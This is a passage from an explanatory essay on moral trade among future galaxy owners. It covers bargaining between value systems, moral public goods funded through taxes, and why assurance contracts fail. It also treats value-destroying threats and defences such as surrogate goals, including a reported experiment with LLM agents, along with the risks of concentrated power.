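Altruists' prospects therefore depend on how many other people have linear preferences. Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough guess is that altruists' share of the people with roughly linear preferences will be about ten times their share of humanity. If one person in 100 is altruistic, altruists will be about one in ten of the people who always want more galaxies. If nearly all altruists have linear preferences, this guess implies that about a tenth of humanity does.

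Suppose everyone starts with equal resources, and people who are easily satisfied sell their distant galaxies in equal shares to people with unlimited wants. The altruists' share of those galaxies would rise from 1% to about 10%. That is far less than the utilitarians got in the Milky Way example, because most of the galaxies would go to other buyers.

The tenfold figure depends on how few people today have cosmic-scale aims, and on how many of those people are altruists. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this could change for two reasons. Reflection with the help of superintelligent AI could lead many more people to linear views, and great wealth could make linear preferences, including selfish ones, dominate. If half of humanity came to have linear preferences, the figure would fall from 10 in N to 2 in N.

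### When people bargain, and what happens if they fail

There are usually many deals that both sides prefer to no deal. A standard way to predict which one they will choose is the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, each measured relative to what that side would get if talks failed.

Tomasik applies this to the deep ecologists and animal welfarists. He assumes that if the welfarists get a score of A, the ecologists can get at most 100 − A²/100. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning the race, failed talks are worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists, so the solution maximises

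(A − 20)(100 − A²/100 − 80).

The result is about 34 for the welfarists and 88 for the ecologists. If each side had a 50% chance, the same formula would give them about 61 and 63. The possible deals are the same in both cases, so the welfarists do worse in the first only because they would do worse if talks failed.

A weaker side can improve its position if it has something useful to offer. Tomasik imagines a group that wants paperclips and has twice the power of a group that wants staples, so the staple group would normally get a third of the resources. If someone invents a staple that can hold a paperclip inside it, the staple group can offer to make some paperclips too, in exchange for more than a third of the resources.

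The date of the bargain could matter just as much. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider people with quasilinear preferences, the mix of diminishing and linear wants described earlier. If these people entered a Nash bargain now, they might get most of what they want just by becoming comfortable. Once they are rich, they will already have those comforts and will have only their linear wants left to bargain over.

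A simple example shows how large the effect could be. A selfish person values a comfortable life at 9 and ownership of all distant galaxies at 1, with half the galaxies worth half as much. An altruist values all the galaxies at 1 and nothing else. Comforts use almost no resources, and if talks fail, both people get nothing. If the selfish person gets comforts and a share y of the galaxies, the product of the two gains is

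(9 + y)(1 − y).

This product is largest when y is 0, so the altruist gets every galaxy. If they wait to bargain until the selfish person is comfortable whatever happens, the product becomes y(1 − y), which is largest when y is ½, so the altruist gets only half. If the selfish person also owns 90% of the galaxies by then and would keep them if talks failed, the altruist gets only 10%, unless they find a hybrid good.

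Early bargaining may have another advantage. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in a note to *Convergence and Compromise* that people don't yet know what they would value after long reflection. People might therefore agree now to follow a widely accepted way of reflecting that they would reject once they knew where it led.

But altruists could also settle too soon. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small but could grow a lot, so he wouldn't want it to accept a poor deal early. He compares this to founders deciding whether to sell a young company now or wait for a better price and risk getting less.

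Distance limits how long groups with different values can wait to make a deal. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, is about 110 million light-years across. If representatives from its edges met at the centre and sent their decisions home, one round of talks would take about 110 million years. Tomasik therefore thinks it would be easiest to divide the universe before the first probes leave. Each group could receive its own region, or every probe could carry the same agreed mix of values, which would stop anyone from cheating by settling more than their share. Either plan works only if the AI systems that settle the galaxies keep their goals for billions of years. Tomasik thinks this would be very hard, so distant regions might develop different values and eventually come into conflict.

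## Goods that many people value a little

When two people both always want more resources, a hybrid good can at most double what they get between them. Large groups can sometimes gain far more from another kind of moral trade, in which each person gives up something only they value and the group uses the resources for something they all value a little.

A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Forethought's examples include poverty relief, animal welfare, environmental protection, art, science and a lower risk of human extinction. An ordinary public good such as street lighting benefits the people who pay for it, whereas someone who wants factory farming to end may get nothing for themselves when it does. The two kinds can overlap, since a person can want to prevent extinction both to stay alive and for the sake of future generations.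 But people will never visit most of the galaxies they might own, so the main benefit they can get from using those galaxies well is moral.

People tend to spend too little on public goods because of free-riding. Each person would rather pay their share than go without the good, but would like it even better if others paid. For ordinary public goods, there is sometimes a partial solution. For example, the fees that ships had to pay when they came into port may once have funded lighthouses. But nobody can charge a fee for the satisfaction of knowing that poverty has ended.

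### Where the idea comes from

Forethought traces the idea to Milton Friedman, who wrote in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that the sight of poverty distressed him and that he would benefit equally from its relief whoever paid for it. People might therefore all be willing to contribute, "provided everyone else did", but give less without that assurance. He thought public pressure could make sure that others contributed in a small community, but that this would be much harder in a large, impersonal one.

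Friedman opposed most government programmes, but he accepted this argument for using taxes to guarantee a minimum income. Under his proposal, people who earned less than the tax exemption would receive a fraction of the difference. With an exemption of $600 and a rate of 50%, someone with no income would get $300. He saw no way to decide how generous the system should be except by asking how much tax most people were willing to impose on themselves.

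Hochman and Rodgers formalized the idea in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution* (1969). In their example, Mutt earns $10,000 and Jeff earns $3,000. If Mutt is happier when Jeff is less poor, a transfer from Mutt to Jeff can leave both better off. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it helps someone and harms nobody. People can support this transfer without judging that Jeff's gain matters more than Mutt's loss, because Mutt gains too.

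With only two people, Mutt would probably give Jeff the money. When there are many people like Mutt, each can wait for the others to give, so Hochman and Rodgers argued that people would "choose to compel themselves" through taxes. In one of their examples, five people earn between $1,000 and $5,000, and each wants to give every poorer person 5% of the gap between their incomes. The richest person pays $500, the poorest receives $500, and the tax rate on additional income rises from 5% to 20%. Even the people who pay the most can therefore prefer a progressive tax to no tax. The example assumes that everyone has the same tastes, that taxes don't make people work less, and that nobody can free-ride by hiding what they want.

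According to Kuehn's *The Hardest of All the Problems* (2022), the economist James Buchanan at first made an even broader case for redistribution than his colleagues did, but had largely rejected that approach by the mid-1970s.

Christiano (2020), in *Moral public goods*, gave the idea its current name and showed how little altruism it requires. He imagined a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles, where each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants. Each noble cares as much about themselves as about all the peasants together, so they care a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves. A coin does 10,000 times as much for a peasant as for a noble. Giving a coin away is therefore worth only a hundredth as much to a noble as keeping it, and no noble gives anything. But a tax of one coin on every noble gives the peasants a thousand coins. Each noble values that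 ten times as much as the one coin it costs them, so all the nobles should vote for the tax.

Christiano was replying to a libertarian argument that donations can feed the poor as well as taxes can. Forethought notes the irony that David Friedman, Milton Friedman's son, made that argument.

### A million people with a galaxy each

Forethought's February 2026 paper applies the idea to the far future. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. They can fill it with copies of themselves, which nobody else cares about, or with a consensus good that everyone values, such as civilisations of happy, flourishing people. Everyone has linear preferences and values a galaxy of their own copies 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of the consensus good.

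Let one galaxy of the consensus good be worth 1 to each person. If everyone makes copies of themselves, each person gets 1,000. If everyone funds the consensus good, each person gets 1,000,000, because they value all million galaxies, not only their own. Funding the consensus good therefore makes everyone a thousand times better off by their own standards, without anyone becoming less selfish.

Nobody has a reason to do this alone. An owner who switches from copies to the consensus good loses 1,000 and gains 1. Even if everyone else has switched, an owner who keeps making copies gets 999,999 from the others' galaxies and 1,000 from their own, slightly more than they would get by switching.

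Any group of more than 1,000 people gains by making the deal, even if others stay out. If 10,000 people join, each gets 10,000 instead of 1,000. But the people who stay out get 11,000, because they benefit from the consensus good and still have their copies.

### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

A fuller model adds ordinary comforts. Each person has the utility function

U = √x + 0.025y + 5×10<sup>−12</sup>·g,

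where x is what they spend on basics such as food, shelter and luxuries, y is what they spend on personal projects such as copies of themselves, and g is what everyone together spends on the consensus good. The world has $100 trillion. When 10 billion people share it equally, each has $10,000.

As in the earlier example with the same first two terms, a person spends $400 on basics before personal projects become a better use of money. A dollar spent on the consensus good adds only 5×10<sup>−12</sup>, one five-billionth of what a dollar spent on personal projects adds. A dictator who owns everything therefore buys none of the consensus good, and neither do 10 billion people who each decide alone.

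Now suppose all 10 billion agree that each will contribute one more dollar. Each person gives up $1, and spending on the consensus good rises by $10 billion, which adds

10<sup>10</sup> × 5×10<sup>−12</sup> = 0.05

to everyone's utility. That is twice what a dollar adds when someone spends it on a personal project. It is also more than another dollar of basics adds once a person has spent $100 on them, because 1/(2√100) = 0.05. So each person keeps $100 for basics and contributes $9,900.

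| Who decides | Basics | Personal projects | Consensus good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, each alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination raises each person's utility from 260 to 505. The gain is much smaller than in the galaxy example because this group is only twice the minimum size at which the deal benefits its members, while the group in that example was 1,000 times the minimum.

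With fewer than 5 billion people, the deal would not be worthwhile. If 4 billion people shared the same wealth, for example, a dollar from each would add only 0.02 to everyone's utility, so they would spend nothing on the consensus good. With more than 5 billion, they would spend nearly everything on it. How widely people need to share power therefore depends on how many times more they value their own projects than the consensus good. Forethought tentatively finds ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible. Nobody has measured these ratios for the things people might want after they own galaxies.

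If coordination worked this well, differences in generosity would matter much less than when each person decides alone. In a group of 10 billion, someone who values their own projects a thousand times as much as the consensus good would vote to spend nearly everything on the consensus good, and so would someone who values them a million times as much. Forethought concludes that, as long as nearly everyone cares a little, how altruistic people are may matter less than what they care about.

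### Other kinds of preference

These results depend on linear preferences, for which Forethought offers some theoretical support. For example, someone may think that the value of doing good here shouldn't depend on how much good already exists in distant galaxies. Given some standard technical assumptions, only views on which value is proportional to population size (at a given level of wellbeing) meet this condition. But this argument is about moral preferences, and people's preferences for copies of themselves or monuments may be far from linear.

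Forethought therefore tried other utility functions. The table shows the share of all resources that goes to the consensus good under these functions in small examples.

| Preferences | One dictator | Many people, each alone | Many people who coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, as above | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Diminishing returns on both kinds of good | 1% | 0.0001% | 99% |
| Personal wants with a sharp limit | 99.99% | 90% | 90% |
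| Fixed shares | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The second row assumes diminishing returns. Each of 10,000 people has the utility function √x + k√g, where k is 0.1, x is all personal spending, and g is consensus spending. The ratio of consensus spending to personal spending is k² under a dictator, k²/N if N people each decide alone, and k²·N if they coordinate.

The dictator spends more on the consensus good than 10,000 uncoordinated people with the same total wealth, because each of them has less to spend and so gains more from another dollar spent on themselves. Coordination more than makes up for this by making each person's contribution bring in 10,000 times as much, so coordinated people spend the most. Forethought shows that this order holds whenever utility is x<sup>a</sup> + k·g<sup>b</sup> with both exponents between 0 and 1.

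On this model, many independent owners who can't coordinate would produce less of the consensus good than a dictator would. But this assumes the dictator has the same preferences as everyone else. A real dictator might not care about the consensus good at all, whereas among 10,000 people at least some probably would.

**A sharp limit.** In the third row, utility is min(1, x) + k·g, so each person wants only one unit of resources for themselves. A thousand people share 10,000 units, and k is 0.0005. A dictator spends one unit on personal wants and 9,999 on the consensus good. If the thousand people coordinate, a unit from each adds 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5 to everyone's utility. Spending that unit on themselves adds 1, so they satisfy their own wants first, which leaves 9,000 units for the consensus good. Spreading power therefore reduces spending on the consensus good here, even with perfect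 coordination. But the loss would be tiny in a rich world. If each person had a million units, personal wants would use only a millionth of them.

People with the Cobb–Douglas preferences described earlier spend the same fraction of their resources on the consensus good whatever it costs. Coordination in effect makes the good much cheaper, but it doesn't change the fraction they spend on it. Spreading or concentrating wealth doesn't change that fraction either.

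Forethought thinks this row resembles how people behave now, because people who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than others rarely start giving a much larger share of their income. A person might behave this way if their selfish and altruistic parts had struck a bargain over the budget. In that case, the altruistic part cares about how much this person gives rather than how much of the good exists, so the good is not really a public good for this person.

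Research on charity also suggests that people care about their own giving. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, examined a model in which donors care only about the total that a cause receives. In this model, the fraction of people who give shrinks to zero as the economy grows, which does not match real charity. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, added a "warm glow", meaning satisfaction from the act of giving. Without it, the model predicts that government spending on a cause will fully replace private donations. The German data described earlier fit the warm-glow model better, because German households still give something to charity even though their taxes fund a large welfare state.

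If warm glow explains much of today's giving, donations are a poor measure of how much people would pay if everyone else paid too. Support for welfare taxes is more relevant to the coordination argument. The amount of support suggests that voters are not pure fixed-share givers, even if some of them partly want insurance for themselves.

### Why voluntary deals tend to fail

Voluntary contracts don't stop people from free-riding on moral public goods, because free-riders never sign them. Forethought at first hoped that advanced AI would let people fund these goods through such contracts, without a government, because AI could make the contracts easy to negotiate and impossible to break.

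An assurance contract tries to solve the free-rider problem by binding people only if enough others sign. If everyone who cares about the good must sign, nobody can free-ride, because one refusal cancels the whole deal. But this also makes the contract fragile. Among millions of people, someone will refuse out of spite or confusion, or because the organisers misjudged what that person wanted.

A contract that needs only 90% of people to sign could still take effect if a few refused, but it brings back the temptation to free-ride. Forethought models a group of 1,000 people who each value a dollar spent on the consensus good 1% as much as a dollar for themselves. If at least 900 sign, each signer pays $1. With exactly 900 signers, the $900 spent is worth $9 to each person in the group, so each signer gains $8 and each non-signer gains $9.

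Signing makes a difference only if exactly 899 others sign. In that case, it gains the signer $8. If 900 or more others sign, the signer has paid $1 for something that would have happened anyway, and if fewer than 899 sign, nobody pays. When people can't see what others decide, they are indifferent between signing and refusing if

8 × P(exactly 899 others sign) = P(900 or more others sign).

This holds when each person signs with about 89.5% probability. The contract then takes effect only about a third of the time, although everyone would gain from it.

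A larger group can be more likely to succeed because, if people's preferences stay the same, it gains more from the deal. But each signature also becomes very unlikely to decide the outcome, so the gains have to be enormous. With 100 million people who value the consensus good 0.1% as much as their own spending, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it 0.001% as much, it succeeds 0.001% of the time, even though each signer would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900.

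A rough calculation shows why $900 isn't enough. When about 90% of 100 million people sign, the chance that one more signature decides the result is at most about 1 in 7,500, so the expected benefit of signing is at most about 12 cents. If the contract has an even chance of succeeding without this signature, the expected waste is about 50 cents.

Forethought considers some repairs and finds that none of them removes the problem:

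- A dominant assurance contract pays signers a small sum if the deal fails. This makes signing slightly more attractive, but people free-ride because they hope the deal will succeed without them, and the payment does nothing about that.
- Quadratic funding attracts donors by matching their gifts, but someone has to provide the matching money. Without taxes, it is unclear who would.
- Social norms can shame people who don't contribute. Forethought thinks this works best in communities of hundreds or thousands, as Friedman did. Norms also don't reliably favour the most valuable causes, and people can't easily renegotiate them.

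Forethought also cites a proof that certain kinds of one-shot voluntary scheme cannot guarantee that everyone contributes to a good that nobody can be excluded from. Schemes with several rounds, in which people see who has contributed so far, might do better, but Forethought has spent less time on these.

Better knowledge of what people want could create a new problem. If everyone were perfectly rational and an organiser could read their preferences, a contract that required every invited person to sign might work, because the organiser would invite only people who were sure to accept. But people who expected this would have a reason to alter their own minds so that they no longer cared about the good. The organiser would then leave them out and the others would pay, which by their original values is better than paying themselves. Everyone who cares about the good has the same incentive,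 and if they all acted on it, nobody would pay for the good.

An organiser could respond by promising in advance to invite everyone who has ever cared about the good, and to cancel the deal if any of them refuses. Someone who erased their concern and then refused to join would stop the good from being produced, instead of getting it for free. This requires a way to check what people used to value. It also starts a race between organisers to make the promise and people to change their values first. Some people would refuse to erase a moral concern to save money, but they would still lose out to anyone who did, and a deal that needs every signature would fail if many people did so.

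### Paying through taxes

Forethought concludes that taxation is currently the best way to fund moral public goods. Unlike a donation, a vote for a tax commits everyone else to pay too. In the million-galaxy example, a person who would never give up their own galaxy would still vote for a law that made everyone contribute.

This leads Forethought to favour spreading power widely under one government, or a fairly small number of them, that can tax people to fund goods they vote for. Sharing power among more people increases the gains from coordination, but only if something can make them all contribute. Forethought is therefore wary of a libertarian future in which owners have complete control over their galaxies, and of a universe divided among millions of independent states.

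States already have this difficulty with each other. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income as foreign aid, and most have never done so. Free-riding may be part of the reason, since each country can leave helping the poor to the others, but voters may also care little about people abroad.

A tax can also take money from people who don't value what it buys, and minorities may pay for the majority's causes while their own get nothing. Friedman worried that a system "under which the great majority tax themselves willingly" to help the poor could turn into one where a majority taxes an unwilling minority for its own benefit. He saw no safeguard except the voters' self-restraint.

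Hochman and Rodgers found signs that real taxes did not match their theory when they compared it with estimates of what American families paid in taxes and received in benefits in 1960. If taxpayers' concern for the poor had shaped the system, the poorest families should have gained the most. But families with incomes under $2,000 received about $441 more in benefits than they paid in taxes, while those with incomes between $2,000 and $3,000 received about $1,110 more. Hochman and Rodgers suggested that the very poor might have almost no political power, though they also thought that private help in rural areas or flaws in the estimates could explain the gap.

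If political power was the reason, the same thing could happen to beings who can't vote, such as animals or digital minds. Even if all taxpayers cared about them a little, the money might still go to groups with more influence.

### What people would choose to fund

Coordination helps only when people share some values but not all. People who shared all their values would fund the same things without a deal, and people who shared none would have nothing to fund together. Groups that share some goals can still make deals among themselves, even if the rest of the world doesn't join.

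The value of such a deal depends on what people agree to fund. In the formula V = s·a + (1 − s)·b, coordination can push s close to 1, so the total depends almost entirely on a, the value density of the consensus good. With s at 0.99 and a at 0.5, the total is about 0.5. But if selfish spending has a value density of 0.001 and people agree to keep 99% of the galaxies as untouched nature reserves, which Forethought treats as worthless, coordination lowers the total from 0.001 to 0.00001. If they agree on something harmful, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers, with a value density of −0.1, the total is about −0.1.

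Forethought doesn't expect bad consensus goods to outweigh good ones, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. If there is no moral truth beyond what people value, and people's values largely converge, most people should be happy with the result by their own standards. If there is an objective moral truth, many people may care at least slightly about the best use of resources, which would make that use a natural thing to agree on.

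But the most widely shared good could fall well short of the best. Humans may care most about minds like their own and fill the galaxies with happy human societies, even if other kinds of minds could have far more joy or freedom with the same resources. Bargaining with a wider range of minds might correct this bias, as "Cooperation with distant agents one cannot contact" discusses.

People may also prefer to coordinate in smaller groups. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who gets 1 unit of value from each unit of resources spent on personal projects, 0.01 from each unit spent on the nation and 0.0001 from each unit spent on a good that all humanity values. The world has 10 billion people, and a billion of them are nationalists of the same nation. For each unit of their own that they contribute, the two deals give the nationalist:

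- national good: 1 billion × 0.01 = 10 million
- global good: 10 billion × 0.0001 = 1 million

The national deal is ten times better for the nationalist, although either deal is far better than acting alone. In general, people prefer the smaller group when its size multiplied by the value they place on its good exceeds the same product for the larger group.

If the world consisted of ten such nations, each would fund its own good, and nobody would fund the one that all 10 billion people value. People with the same preferences in a nation of 50 million would get only 500,000 from the national deal, so they would choose the global one. In a nation of 100 million, the two deals would be equally good for them. Large nations would therefore be the hardest to bring into a global agreement.

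## Threats, concentrated power and other ways trade can fail

Someone who can sell altruists a good outcome can often also charge them for not causing a bad one. In the earlier example of extortion, Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob, who cares about them, pays her. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the same case and add that Alice may spend the payment on things Bob considers worthless. Whether or not he pays, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

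This is a value-destroying threat, a commitment to do something another party thinks is terrible unless that party makes concessions. Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob loves, or to withhold something good. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry less about these versions, because causing a specific harm usually gives more leverage for the same resources.

Altruists are unusually exposed to such threats. Because Bob cares about animals everywhere, Alice can threaten to harm animals on her own property. If he cared only about his own galaxy, she would have to threaten to attack it, and laws or defences might stop her. Better technology may not help him, because if AI makes unbreakable contracts possible, Alice can use one to prove that she will carry out her threat.

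There is little public writing on threats, partly because learning about them can make people more likely to use them. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied the subject in depth.

### How a little harm can cancel a lot of good

Suppose a share t of all resources goes on carrying out threats, and each of those units does w times as much harm as the best use of a unit does good. If everything else has an average value density of v, the future is worth

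(1 − t)v − tw.

Suppose threats use 1% of resources and everything else is perfect (v = 1). If good and bad weigh equally (w = 1), the future scores 0.98, losing 0.01 because those resources do no good and another 0.01 because they do harm. But if bad weighs 100 times as much as good (w = 100), the score is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and the future is worse than extinction. Forethought uses both cases to show how much the score depends on w.

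There are several reasons w might be high. Some moral views give suffering more weight than happiness. Others limit how good a future can be but not how bad it can get. Terrible experiences might also take fewer resources to create than wonderful ones. MacAskill estimates in draft work that someone unsure which moral view is right should give bads about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods.

The future's total value falls to zero when t reaches v/(v + w):

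| Harm per unit (w) | Share of threats that cancels a perfect future (v = 1) | Share that cancels a future with v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 4 | 20% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 9% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1% |

The last column is more realistic if altruists spend a tenth of resources well and the rest does little good or harm. If w is 10, threats that use only 1% of resources would then cancel everything the altruists achieve. These figures assume threateners cause the worst harm they can. Most might choose something milder, and they never have to carry out a threat that works.

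Threats do damage even when the victim gives in, because they transfer resources. Suppose altruists own 10% of all resources and think bads weigh 100 times as much as goods. By their standards, someone spending 0.1% of all resources on the worst possible harm would be as bad as losing everything they own. So a person with a thousandth of the world's resources could in principle extort a hundred times that amount from them by threatening to do this. Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats themselves. They could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

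### Refusing, banning and deflecting threats

Bob's simplest defence is to commit never to pay. If Alice believes him, she gains nothing by threatening. But if she doesn't, or if she wants a reputation for carrying out her threats, the animals suffer anyway. Threateners might also punish people for making such commitments, to discourage others from doing the same.

A law against threats would protect people who can't protect themselves. Courts already punish extortion and blackmail, and may cancel a contract signed under duress. But it is hard for the law to distinguish threats from ordinary bargaining. Bob may legally ask Alice for money because he will be sad without it, even if his sadness distresses her. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that no legal system has yet made the distinction in a way that rules out value-destroying threats. They also doubt that every group would agree to such a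 law and keep to it. A group that expects to gain from threats has a reason to refuse.

Another proposal accepts that threats will happen and tries to make them harmless. *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), credits the idea to unpublished work that the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld did there in 2016. Tobias Baumann named the idea and published the first account of it in 2017. His *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes someone who fears death threats and decides to care intensely about something meaningless, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. The hope is that extortionists will threaten to make the sphere instead. If the person refuses to give in and the extortionist carries out the threat, nobody dies.

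Few humans could change their values like this, but people might build AI agents that have surrogate goals from the start. An agent bargaining for Bob could treat platinum spheres as just as bad as cruelty to animals. Bob would still lose resources whenever his agent gave in to a threat, so the method removes only the harm done when someone carries a threat out.

The method also has to satisfy several conditions that are hard to meet together:

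- **Alice must find spheres as good a target as animals.** If spheres are harder to make, she will keep threatening the animals. If they are much easier, Bob has made himself a more attractive victim. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that Alice may know things about her own costs that Bob doesn't. To be safe, he would have to make spheres a better target than animals, which weakens his bargaining position.
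- **Alice must believe that Bob's agent cares about spheres.** People usually judge what others value by watching what they do, but the agent should not waste resources on preventing spheres when nobody is making threats. The less the goal affects its ordinary behaviour, the less believable the goal is. Baumann hopes that designers will be able to make an AI's goals visible to everyone.
- **Altruists must coordinate.** If a thousand people care about animals and each chooses a different surrogate, a threat against animals still puts pressure on all of them at once, while a threat against one surrogate affects one person. Alice may well prefer the animals.

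Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried the idea on language models. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens an AI agent's owner, for example by promising to spend $100 on negative advertisements. In a second version of each, the threatener promises to burn the same amount of money instead. They aimed to make the agent give in to the second kind of threat exactly as often as to the first.

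Simply instructing the model to do this worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better. So did a three-step method, in which the model checks for a money-burning threat, rewrites it as an ordinary threat, then responds to the rewritten version in a fresh context that doesn't mention surrogate goals. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the model's choices by only about 1–5%.

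These results show that developers could probably give an AI agent a simple surrogate goal. The experiments used older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so newer ones may do better. However, the agents could only give in or refuse, and every money-burning threat had an obvious ordinary equivalent. Oesterheld and colleagues also tested only how the target responds, so it is still unknown whether a threatener would believe in the new goal and switch to threatening it.

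### Making conflict less costly for both sides

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which are commitments that leave everyone at least as well off however the conflict would have gone. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate them with a version of Chicken, the game in which each player can dare or swerve. Before playing, the two sides agree to replace the game with another that has better payoffs:

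| What the players do | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The players therefore face the same strategic choice and should make the same moves as before, but neither can end up worse off. This matters because they might never agree on a particular outcome. If each expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who swerves.

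In this example, the better payoffs come from another option the second player has, called Concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. No sensible player would choose it in the original game. But if the first player dares and the second swerves in the new game, the two can carry out Concede and have the first player hand over 3, leaving them with 5 and 3.

Even a threatener has reason to sign such an agreement, which is an advantage over legal bans. But both sides must make binding commitments before the conflict starts. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies a version that relies only on promises that other players or an outside observer can check afterwards. The agreement also doesn't change the balance of power. The side that would have won by daring still wins, and if both dare, both still suffer, though less.

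### Verdicts by type of moral view

How much threats matter depends on how a moral view adds up good and bad. A view is bounded above if it sets a limit on how good any future can be. The bounded views that matter here are those with a limit low enough for humanity to approach, because, as noted earlier, a limit on the value of the whole universe makes little practical difference.

Bounded views can sum goods and bads either jointly or separately. Suppose that x good star systems are worth x/(1 + x), so that one scores 0.5 and no number can score more than 1. Bad star systems count the same way with a minus sign. Consider a future with ten good systems and one bad one. If they are summed jointly, the bad system cancels one good system, and the remaining nine score 0.9. If they are summed separately, the good systems score 0.91 and the bad one scores −0.5, for a total of 0.41. On the separate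 method, a future with five good systems and no bad ones would be better, at 0.83.

Forethought uses these distinctions to judge whether trade would lead to a mostly great future, one that scores above 0.5. The middle column covers the case where people spend a small but meaningful fraction of resources carrying out threats.

| Moral view | With threats | Without threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded above, summed jointly, bads not much heavier | Likely | Likely |
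| Bounded above, summed jointly, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded above and below, summed separately | Unlikely; zero at best | Likely |
| Bounded above only, summed separately | Unlikely; probably worse than extinction | Likely |
| Unbounded above, bads not much heavier | Uncertain; unlikely without good hybrids | Unlikely without good hybrids |
| Unbounded above, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Unlikely without good hybrids |

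Only the first view implies a clearly good outcome when there are threats, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find views that sum jointly rather implausible. If millions of galaxies of happiness exactly balanced galaxies of misery, then on such a view, adding one pleasant solar system could turn the future from no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

The right-hand column looks too optimistic for views that sum separately. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse's own argument, if humanity settled all 10<sup>22</sup> reachable stars and a single star system was bad, the future would score no more than about 0.5 on such a view. Even without threats, suffering as a side effect, as on factory farms, could easily take up more than one star in 10<sup>22</sup>.

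For total utilitarians, whose view is unbounded, preventing threats stops large losses but doesn't make trade sufficient. They still need either a large share of resources or hybrid goods that score well on their view. Since nobody knows which view is correct, Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if this requires large sacrifices. They also recommend giving a small fraction of resources to easily satisfied views, because that could be enough to bring about a near-best future by those views' standards.

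### When only a few people hold power

Altruists can't trade for galaxies if none of them has anything to trade. If a fraction p of humanity holds a certain view and n people chosen at random hold all the power, the chance that at least one of them holds the view is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

For a view that one person in 1,000 holds, this gives:

| Size of ruling group | Chance that it includes a holder |
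|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

If power is split equally within the group, holders together start with 0.1% of it on average, whatever the group's size. A group of ten usually has no holder, but when it has one, that person controls a tenth of everything. Without trade, a total utilitarian would expect the same amount of value from a group of any size. Trade changes this because holders with even a small share can gain a lot by bargaining. If a single holder were enough to secure half of all galaxies this way, holders would get 0.5% of galaxies on average with ten rulers and about 32% with 1,000.

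For rarer views, the group has to be larger. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider trade promising if at least about one person in a million (about 8,000 people today) would come to hold the correct view and act on it. At that rate, a random group of 1,000 people would have only a 0.1% chance of including one.

Real rulers are not a random sample. People who seize power may be more ambitious and less scrupulous than average, which would make altruistic views rarer among them. But if the leaders of AI companies took power, views about the distant future might be more common among them than in the general population. Rulers also tend to choose allies who agree with them, so a group of 1,000 could be hardly more varied than a group of ten.

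Concentrated power has one advantage here, which is that fewer rulers can threaten each other. A sole ruler has nobody to extort, but also nobody to trade with and, as in the dictator model earlier, no one to share the cost of a consensus good. (How a human ruler compares with an AI one comes up under "Diversity of values as protection against moral error".)

Power can also become concentrated without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, MacAskill said he expects people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems. A few people at a few companies currently decide the character of those systems. If billions of people take moral advice from the same handful of systems, their views may end up less varied than we would expect from so many people.

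### When majorities forbid what minorities value

Even when altruists have a share of power, the law may stop them from using it. A majority can vote to ban something it doesn't care about, even if a minority values it highly. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of MDMA and psychedelics. Distributing them is a crime in most rich countries, although a minority values them highly and they are arguably not very harmful to society.

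A similar ban in space could prevent far more good. Suppose most voters find digital minds unsettling and forbid anyone to create them. If the best lives are digital, total utilitarians could own nearly every galaxy and still achieve only a small part of what was possible. They could buy an exemption only if the political system lets people trade votes or permissions.

A government strong enough to make everyone contribute to a consensus good is also strong enough to ban whatever most voters dislike, which complicates the case for funding moral public goods through taxes. Constitutional rights are the usual protection against such bans, but someone has to decide in advance which activities they cover, and the most valuable activities may not exist yet.

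The voting method matters too. People may vote to show loyalty to their group instead of considering what the decision will do. Moorhouse and MacAskill also distinguish between procedures that give people what they want, as when friends order dinner together, and procedures that combine people's best guesses about what is right, as when doctors try to agree on a diagnosis. A vote on how to use the galaxies could be either kind, and the results could be very different.

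### Early lock-in, and futures that nobody chooses

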